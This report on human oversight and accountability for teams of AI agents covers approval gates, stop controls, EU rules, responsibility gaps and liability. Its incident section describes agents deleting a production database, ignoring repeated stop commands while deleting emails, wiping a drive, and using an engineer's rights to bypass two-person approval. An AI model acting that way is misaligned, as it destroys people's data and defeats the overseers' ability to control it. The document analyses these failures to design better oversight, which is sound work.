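In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what people could do when real agents failed. They searched 3,754 records in two public AI incident databases, screened 950 candidates against the original news reports, and kept 695 in which a deployed agent caused harm through its dealings with people. They grouped descriptions of 200 incidents into types of failure, revised the types over more than 16 rounds, then coded the full set.

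The 695 incidents involved 12 failure modes. One incident can involve several modes, so the counts per mode add up to more than 695. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents, meaning a person took part at each step, and high in the other 242, meaning the agent led the work and people only delegated, approved or observed.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
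| | They can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | They can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| | It goes beyond what they asked for | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 38 |
| | The failure is visible but too fast to stop | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
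| | Nobody can undo or repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 56 | 13 |
| | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| | People become unhealthily dependent on it | 54 | 5 |

The counts reflect what journalists and others reported, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so some of the difference between the last two columns may come from newer products rather than autonomy. Wang and colleagues didn't code how many people supervised each agent, so the taxonomy can't be used to compare one supervisor with several. It is most useful as a list of situations in which a human reviewer gave no protection.

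Sometimes people couldn't see what an agent was doing wrong. One user asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't tell which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

In other cases, people saw what an agent was doing but couldn't stop it. A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails were permanently gone.

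Undoing the damage could also be impossible. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Another agent was testing what it could do with a gym's booking system when it removed a stranger from a waiting list, and it couldn't restore their place. The stranger had never used the agent and had no way to object.

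In the incident most relevant to a team, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and took on an engineer's access rights. Changes to the live system normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's rights let Kiro bypass this rule. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Approval can also fail because the agent skips the step, because nobody required it for the action that mattered, or because reviewers approve everything.

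### Which actions need approval, and from whom

These incidents suggest judging each action an agent can take by whether someone can undo it, whether it affects people outside the team, and whether anybody would have time to step in once it starts. An action that is easy to undo and affects only the team can usually go ahead without approval. An action that finishes in nine seconds needs to be checked beforehand, because nobody would have time to stop it.

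In the simulated teams described earlier, approval gates worked best when the team itself chose which actions to put behind them. For the new payment page, the team might choose these:

| Action | Who approves it | If that person is away |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft help page | Nobody, since version history can restore it | Not applicable |
| Change code in a separate copy | Nobody, but automatic tests run | Not applicable |
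| Add code to the release | Developer | A second developer named in advance |
| Publish the help pages | Product manager | Wait until the next working day |
| Deploy the payment page | Product manager and security engineer | The engineer's named deputy, or wait |
| Delete customer records | Developer and security engineer | Wait |

Each gate has a named owner rather than a team. Expertise should matter more than availability when choosing that owner. In another trial at Meta, Rigby and colleagues had the software that suggests reviewers favour those with less work. Programmers skipped the top suggestion when that person didn't know the code well enough, and reviews finished no sooner.

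For the payment page, the team can go further than letting the security engineer hold a deployment and add an approval gate, so that nothing is deployed until the engineer approves it. This can delay everyone if the engineer is on holiday.

The team can solve this by naming a deputy before the absence, with a start and end date. When two approvals are required, the deputy for one approver must not be the other approver. If the manager stands in for the engineer, one person makes both decisions and the second approval adds no check, much as happened when Kiro took on the engineer's access. An agent shouldn't stand in for a reviewer either, even if it has detailed information about that person's views.

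An unanswered request should expire rather than count as approval. The exception is a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using. The team can let one available person approve that fix alone if the deployment tool can reverse it and the absent owner reviews it on returning.

Approvals also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit at the start of a negotiation. A few days later, its owner notices a mistake and cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent never checks again and closes a deal above the new limit. The deployment tool should therefore check every approval when it installs the software.

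### When a second approval is worth its cost

A second approval takes time on every request but helps only when the first reviewer has missed something. It is worth having if

*q* × *m* × *d* × *L* > *t*,

where *q* is the chance that the action contains a serious error, *m* is the share of errors the first reviewer misses, *d* is the share of those that the second catches, *L* is the cost of an error that gets through, and *t* is the cost of the second review.

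Suppose one action in 50 contains a serious error, the first reviewer misses 20% of them, and the second catches 80% of what is left. The first three terms multiply to 0.0032. How much time a second review saves then depends on how much work an error would cause:

| Action | Work caused by an error | Average time saved by a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a help page | 1 hour | 12 seconds |
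| Change an internal report | 100 hours | 19 minutes |
| Deploy the payment page | 5,000 hours | 16 hours |

A four-minute second review is a waste of time for the help page and clearly worthwhile for the other two. A thorough half-hour review is justified only for the payment page. The numbers are invented, and a team will rarely know *q* or *L* accurately, but the savings differ so much that rough guesses are often sufficient.

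The formula also assumes that the first reviewer stays as careful as before. This is more likely if the two reviewers look for different things. The manager can check that the page does what customers need, while the engineer checks how it stores their card details. Each should record a verdict before seeing the other's. These records also help settle who is responsible for a fault that both approved.

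### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will make human oversight compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. The measures listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page include the ability to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

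The same article contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. An organisation that uses one may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second person who just countersigns the first one's decision does not meet this requirement. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

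Article 14 mainly concerns how a system is built, while Article 26 covers the organisations that use it. According to the compliance site agentliability-eu.pages.dev, these organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The site argues that a stop procedure isn't effective if it needs approval from three levels of management. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has two hours to read four hours' worth of requests lacks support.

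None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

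An ordinary software release is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, but a program that ranks job applicants could. The requirement to halt in a safe state is still a useful standard for any team, because stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause damage.

### Stopping and restarting an agent that others depend on

Suppose the deployment agent has installed the new payment page on half of the European servers when the support lead sees customers being charged twice. Ending the agent's program immediately would leave two versions of the page running, and the older one may not be able to read payments recorded by the newer one. A safe stop would finish or reverse the installation on the current server, start no others, and direct customers to a version that works. The team has to decide in advance what state to stop in and practise reaching it, because this is hard to work out while customers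 are losing money.

The stop control must also work when the agent doesn't respond to messages. As the Meta director's experience shows, typing "stop" into the chat isn't enough. Each person allowed to stop the deployment agent needs a control that cuts off its access from outside and works from a phone.

Stopping one agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass the stop signal to its subagents. In case the signal fails, they also suggest a time limit for every agent and a cap on how many can run at once. Agents later in the workflow may also misinterpret a missing result. If the developer stops the testing agent, the deployment agent must treat the missing result as "not tested", not as "no faults found".

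Who may stop an agent depends on what other work would stop with it. The developer can halt the coding agent at any time, since little else is affected in the first hour. Stopping the deployment agent, however, can delay everyone. Under the earlier rule, which still works well here, anyone on the release team can pause it for half an hour, but only the security engineer can hold it for longer. Pausing the agent should automatically alert the people whose work depends on it and record who ordered the pause and why. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, but if colleagues complain about every one of them, people will hesitate when a pause is needed.

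Restarting deserves more care than stopping, because the fault may still be there. The support lead who paused the agent knows what went wrong for customers but may not be able to tell whether the code is now safe. The team could use this procedure:

1. The person who ordered the stop describes what they saw.
2. The owner of the relevant gate decides whether the cause is fixed or contained. For double charges, that could be the developer, with the security engineer deciding separately if card details are at risk.
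3. If two people stopped the agent for different reasons, each has to lift their own hold.
4. The manager cancels or confirms every order the agent received before the stop, since some will be out of date.
5. The agent restarts in one region, and a named person watches it before it continues elsewhere.

If the half-hour pause ends without a decision, the agent should stay stopped when there is evidence of harm. Otherwise it can resume, so that a vague worry doesn't block the release all night.

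A product manager working alone has none of these disagreements and can stop or restart all six agents. But if customers start being charged twice while the manager is on a plane, nobody else can stop the deployment agent. A one-person arrangement therefore needs a second person who can stop the agents, but who doesn't need to be able to give them work or restart them. Because a veto makes someone a principal, the arrangement is then a small team for the purpose of stopping agents.

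## Assigning responsibility for outcomes

Suppose the new payment page charged 3,000 customers twice before the support lead paused the deployment agent. The team finds that the coding agent had written a function that resends a payment if the bank is slow to reply. The testing agent never simulated a slow reply, the developer approved the code after a quick look, and the product manager released it on an evening when few people were around to notice a problem. People now ask who was responsible, but they mean different things. The customers want to know who will refund them, the head of product wants to know who will explain what happened, and colleagues want to know whom to blame.

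### Four meanings of "responsible"

Anyone or anything that made a difference to the outcome, including the coding agent and the bank's slow server, was one of its causes, but that doesn't imply blame.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or credit. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. The developer could have read the function properly, so it seems fair to assign them some blame. The manager, who can't read code, is hard to blame for the fault but did choose the evening.

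Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. A company can assign it in advance, so the manager may have to account for the release despite doing nothing wrong. Legal liability is an obligation that a court can enforce, such as paying compensation. The customers paid the company, so the company would normally owe the refunds whatever it decides about the developer.

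If the manager had directed all six agents alone, the manager would be the only person on the release to blame or question. In the team, the person who made the mistake, the person who has to explain it and the person who could have prevented it may be three different people.

### When responsibility falls on nobody, or on the wrong person

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The double charge is a small example. The developer relied on the tests, the manager relied on the developer, and the security engineer checked only how the page stores card details, so each can blame someone else with some justification.

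The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on machines that learn. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises his argument that nobody can be held responsible for what such a machine does if nobody could have predicted it, even in principle. This gap can arise with just one person and one agent. If the coding agent had made a mistake that no reasonable review would have caught, the developer would not deserve the blame, and blaming the agent would achieve nothing.

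Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the responsibility gap is four separate problems. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain the system's behaviour, no way for the public to get an explanation from an authority that uses the system, and nobody who felt obliged to prevent the harm beforehand. A team can do most about the last problem, by giving people that duty before the work starts.

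People can also be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the machine by taking the blame. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

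Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but objects to looking no further. In the release, a developer who approved the faulty function after two minutes made a mistake too, but somebody else may have decided that one developer should review 60 changes a day.

| Problem | One person with several agents | Several people with several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Arises only through outsiders, such as the agents' developers | Arises within the team as well |
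| Responsibility gap | Can arise | Can arise, and is easy to confuse with many hands |
| Moral crumple zone | Can arise if an employer or supplier had more control | Can also arise between colleagues |

Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that we needn't worry much about such gaps even where they exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe this as the view that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. The view is persuasive when the question is compensation. The company can refund 3,000 customers without deciding who was at fault, and insurers routinely pay for accidents that were nobody's fault. But a refund doesn't repair the function or stop the company from unfairly disciplining the developer.

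### A theorem about feedback loops

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga presented a theorem that in some systems of people and agents, no division of responsibility can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once.

They give every person and every agent a share of the responsibility for an outcome, written *ρᵢ* for member *i*. The conditions, or axioms, are:

1. **Attributability:** only members who made a causal difference to the outcome have a share.
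2. **Foreseeability bound:** no member's share exceeds the probability that the member could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew when it acted.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum, so that responsibility doesn't dissolve into tiny pieces.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to a feedback loop that contains at least one person and at least one agent. In the release, the developer and two agents form such a loop. The coding agent writes code, the testing agent tests it, the developer comments on the results, and the coding agent revises the code in response.

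It also needs a measure of autonomy. For each agent in a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how much the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The lowest product among these agents is Λ. If |*C*ₘᵢₙ| is the number of members in the smallest loop, the four axioms can't all hold when

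Λ > 1 − 1/|*C*ₘᵢₙ|.

The proof starts with an outcome that only members of the loop can affect. By the first axiom, only they can have a share. To predict the outcome, every member has to predict what a partly independent agent will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no share can exceed 1 − Λ. The shares therefore add up to at most |*C*ₘᵢₙ| × (1 − Λ), and if this is less than 1, the fourth axiom fails. The proof does not use the third axiom.

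Suppose Λ is 0.70 in the loop of three. Each member's share can be at most 0.30, so the shares total at most 0.90 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If Λ is 0.60, each share can be as high as 0.40 and the total can reach 1.20, so the shares can add up to 1.

| Members in the smallest loop | Autonomy threshold | Largest possible total when Λ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
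| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Audits and explanations help only if they make the agents more predictable, which counts in the model as lowering their autonomy. Without a loop, the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of officials who review drafts from AI systems that don't react to them within the same round of decisions.

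### How far the theorem reaches

A loop can contain just one human. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's worked cases, a physician reviews recommendations from two AI systems and feeds new diagnoses back to them. A product manager working alone can form the same kind of loop with two agents, so the theorem doesn't distinguish one person delegating to agents from a team of people and agents.

Oddly, the table also allows larger loops more autonomy, because each new member adds its own allowance. Adding people would then make responsibility easier to assign, which is the opposite of the problem of many hands, where responsibility is harder to assign because many people contributed to the outcome.

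If the three members of the release loop divide responsibility equally, two thirds of it goes to the two agents, which can't pay compensation or lose their jobs. If only people could have shares, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 1 − 1/*h* for a loop with *h* people, which is zero for one person and 0.50 for two. A person alone in a loop with agents could then bear the full responsibility only if Λ were zero. This version does distinguish the two arrangements, and it favours the team, but it has the theorem's other weaknesses.

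One of these is the claim about prediction. If a payment page has charged people twice in nine of its last ten releases, everyone can foresee the next failure, however independent the agents are. An inequality in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes how likely the outcome already was, but the bound they use in the theorem leaves this out. The argument doesn't hold for likely outcomes, though it may hold for surprising ones.

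The theorem also applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. The product manager set the deadline and the company chose the coding agent, so both affected the double charge from outside the loop. It is hard to think of an outcome in an office that outsiders can't affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop produces at least one, but their argument overlooks outsiders who influence what goes into the loop. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this only checks the formulas against one another.

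Responsibility, at least in the sense of blame, doesn't seem to add up to a fixed total. If two people each knowingly approve a dangerous release, both may be fully to blame, and if nobody could have known it was dangerous, perhaps nobody is.

The law doesn't always work with fixed shares either. Under joint and several liability, which many legal systems apply when several parties cause one indivisible harm, the victim can claim the whole loss from any of them but can recover it only once. Three companies that together cause a loss of $90,000 can each face a claim for $90,000, or $270,000 in total. They then divide the loss among themselves, so their final payments add up to $90,000. Completeness therefore describes the final payments reasonably well, but not the claims each company can face.

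Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker fourth axiom, which only requires the shares to reach some fraction *γ*. The threshold then becomes 1 − *γ*/|*C*ₘᵢₙ|. With *γ* = 0.9, the loop of three just passes at an autonomy of 0.70. They also note that the impossibility no longer holds if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, as in some traditions that treat responsibility as collective.

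Institutions often drop the second axiom as well. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer couldn't have foreseen it. This supports Königs's optimism about compensation and suggests that the theorem is better evidence against one strict way of dividing responsibility than against accountability in general.

A result is harder to foresee when people and agents keep reacting to one another, so a team can limit those reactions before someone approves the work. For example, before approving a payment page, a developer can freeze the version so that the coding agent can't change it in response to the review.

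### Calling an agent an employee

People may also hold an agent responsible without relying on a theorem. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager's company has an agent named Kevin, and that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

The interview comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether such labels affect how carefully managers check work. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow chart. In a second session, managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five budget documents or job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or from a human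 employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups. After attention checks, 813 managers remained.

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose companies already listed agents on a chart:

| Outcome in these companies | AI tool | Estimated change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (F1 score) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
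| Asked for another review, at a possible cost | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability the managers gave themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability they gave the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Accuracy fell by about 16% of its starting level. The human label didn't produce a similar fall, so managers checking less when they delegate doesn't fully explain the problem. In The New York Times' *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that managers feel responsible for the mistakes of their human staff and their tools, but less responsible for those of an AI employee.

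If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with agents on a chart, the subgroup has only about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The evidence that the label worked differently in these companies is reasonably strong for accuracy and requests for review, but weaker for accountability. Companies also weren't randomly assigned to put agents on their charts. Those that did tended to be larger and keener on AI, although the researchers found that none of company size, industry or managers' own use of AI reproduced the pattern.

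Some coverage of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), omits the main qualification to its finding about errors. In its notice of the article, BCG, the consulting firm that took part in the research, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was treated as an employee, but doesn't mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

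The extra requests for review can also be interpreted in more than one way. Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers were "kicking it down the road". But the experiment paid managers for requesting review when they had missed more than half of the errors, and charged them for it when they had caught most. In the companies with agents on a chart, the "AI employee" label made managers' requests match their performance more closely. Some of these managers may have sensed that they had done a poor job and reasonably asked for help.

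To answer the question about accountability, managers had to divide 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, their leaders and anyone else, so any points they gave the AI left fewer for people. An investigation can instead record that the agent made the error without reducing the responsibility of the person who was supposed to check its work.

For the release, the safest course is to describe the six agents as tools and put a person's name next to each. The experiment involved a single reviewer, so it doesn't show whether the label would affect a team more or less. But combining the label with a team is worrying, because a reviewer who thinks the agent is accountable and that a colleague will check its work again has two reasons to read less carefully.

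### What courts accept

A company can't count on passing liability to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a simple chatbot, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that charges people's cards.

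A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses, so the customers who paid twice would have to rely on other law, such as their contract with the company.

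None of these rules depends on how many people directed the agents. The customers can usually claim against the company whether one employee was in charge or four, so the difference matters mainly within the company. It matters more if the people work for different companies. If the developer is an outside contractor, the two companies may disagree about who pays for the refunds, so their contract should settle that before the release.

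### A responsibility chart for the release

Inside the company, a common way to assign duties is a responsibility chart, or RACI matrix, named after its four roles. Ronanki (2025), in *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering*, adapts it to people and agents:

- **Responsible (R)** does the work.
- **Accountable (A)** delegates the work and checks the result before it counts as finished.
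- **Consulted (C)** gives advice.
- **Informed (I)** hears about progress but doesn't have to act.

"Responsible" here only means doing the work, so an agent can be responsible for a task without being to blame for anything. Ronanki's most important rule is that no agent may be responsible for a task unless a person is accountable for it. Ronanki allows several accountable people for one task. A stricter version, with exactly one, avoids the trouble that arises when two people each expect the other to check:

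| Task | Product manager | Developer | Security engineer | Support lead | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to ship and when | A, R | C | C | C | None |
| Write and correct the code | I | A | C | None | Coding agent R |
| Test the code | I | A | C | C | Testing agent R |
| Scan for vulnerabilities | I | C | A | None | Scanning agent R |
| Decide whether a flaw should hold the release | I | C | A, R | I | Scanning agent C |
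| Write the release notes and help pages | A | C | None | C | Two writing agents R |
| Install the approved version | A | I | C | I | Deployment agent R |
| Check that the whole release works together | A | R | C | C | Testing agent R |

Deployment needs two approvals, so the chart lists the manager's decision and the security engineer's decision in separate rows. In a one-person arrangement, every A would be in the manager's column. That chart would take a minute to write, but it would show how much one person has to check.

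After the double charge, the head of product can see from the chart whom to ask. The developer explains how the faulty function passed review and why nobody tested slow replies. The manager explains the timing and why the check of the whole release didn't find the problem. Neither of them has to explain everything, which partly solves the problem of many hands.

In Ronanki's scheme, a person doing a task uses their own judgement about advice from people marked C (consulted), whereas an agent should take that advice into account. But the agent must not treat the support lead, who only advises on the help pages, as a principal whose instructions it has to follow.

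Charts are also easy to get wrong. Ronanki's example chart for the planning stage of a software project makes nobody accountable for the product roadmap. The framework allows this only when agents have no influence on the result, but the chart lists two agents as advisers for that task. Software could catch such errors by checking every row against the rules. The framework is still a work in progress, and Ronanki hasn't yet tested whether it improves anything.

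### Does every agent need one owner?

Dunham reports that Wiles advises giving each agent a human owner, whom the company holds responsible if the agent does something wrong. This rule is easy to remember and directly addresses the excuse that "the agent did it".

An owner without control is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system's failures without being able to prevent them. Suppose the company names the product manager as owner of the deployment agent, but the IT department controls the servers, the security engineer can stop the agent, and the supplier can change the underlying model overnight. If a model change causes a double charge, the manager can apologise for it but could not have prevented it.

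*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) separates gaps that concern knowledge from what it calls "control misalignments". By declaring responsibility, the product manager can settle who will explain the double charge to customers, but can't gain access to the supplier's model.

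Before naming an owner, the company should therefore check that the person can see what the agent did, stop it, and change its instructions and permissions, and has enough time to do so. If any of these is missing, the company can provide it or make someone else accountable for that part. For the deployment agent, a named person in IT could be accountable for changes to the model, and the manager could be accountable for which version the agent installs.

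Each agent should still have one owner, but with a more limited role. Anyone can contact the owner when the agent misbehaves, and the owner must find out what went wrong. Owners are responsible for their own decisions and for failing to investigate, but they aren't automatically to blame for other people's decisions.

A manager working alone with six agents usually has the authority to stop and redirect all of them, but may not have the time to supervise them. Whoever assigned one person six agents should answer for that workload. In a team, people may have enough time but lack authority over something a colleague controls.

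### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has published some of the most detailed guidance on these questions, in a framework for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated it in June. The updated version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), starts from the position that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do. It is guidance rather than law, so following it doesn't settle who is liable.

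IMDA suggests that organisations divide duties among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for; product teams build, test and monitor them; security teams protect them from attack; and users follow the rules and report problems. Because these are groups, a company still has to assign each duty to named people.

IMDA gives an example from the consulting firm PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the system is appropriate and has proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the people who use the drafts have to check and approve them. The team that built the system manages its design and any changes to the models, so that users don't have to. This is close to the modest version of ownership, since one person oversees the use of the system while other groups answer for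 the parts they control. IMDA gives no results, so the example shows a plausible way to divide responsibility, but not that this division catches more errors.

Like NIST, IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity. It also recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, such as on its own or for a particular user. This record is especially useful for a shared agent.

To check that oversight is real, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what agents propose and how long each review takes. These figures can also protect the developer after an accident. If they show that reviews got shorter as the queue grew, and that the manager knew, investigators have to examine the queue as well as the missed error.

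For dealings with outside parties, IMDA recommends contracts that clearly set out each party's obligations, including those on security, performance and data protection. It also recommends asking suppliers for logs of what their agents did, and narrowing an agent's job if the supplier can't provide adequate controls. In the double-charge case, the company would want the coding agent's supplier to give notice before changing the model, keep records that investigators can read, and say in the contract what it will pay for. The company still has to refund its customers first, but those terms affect whether it can recover any of the money.
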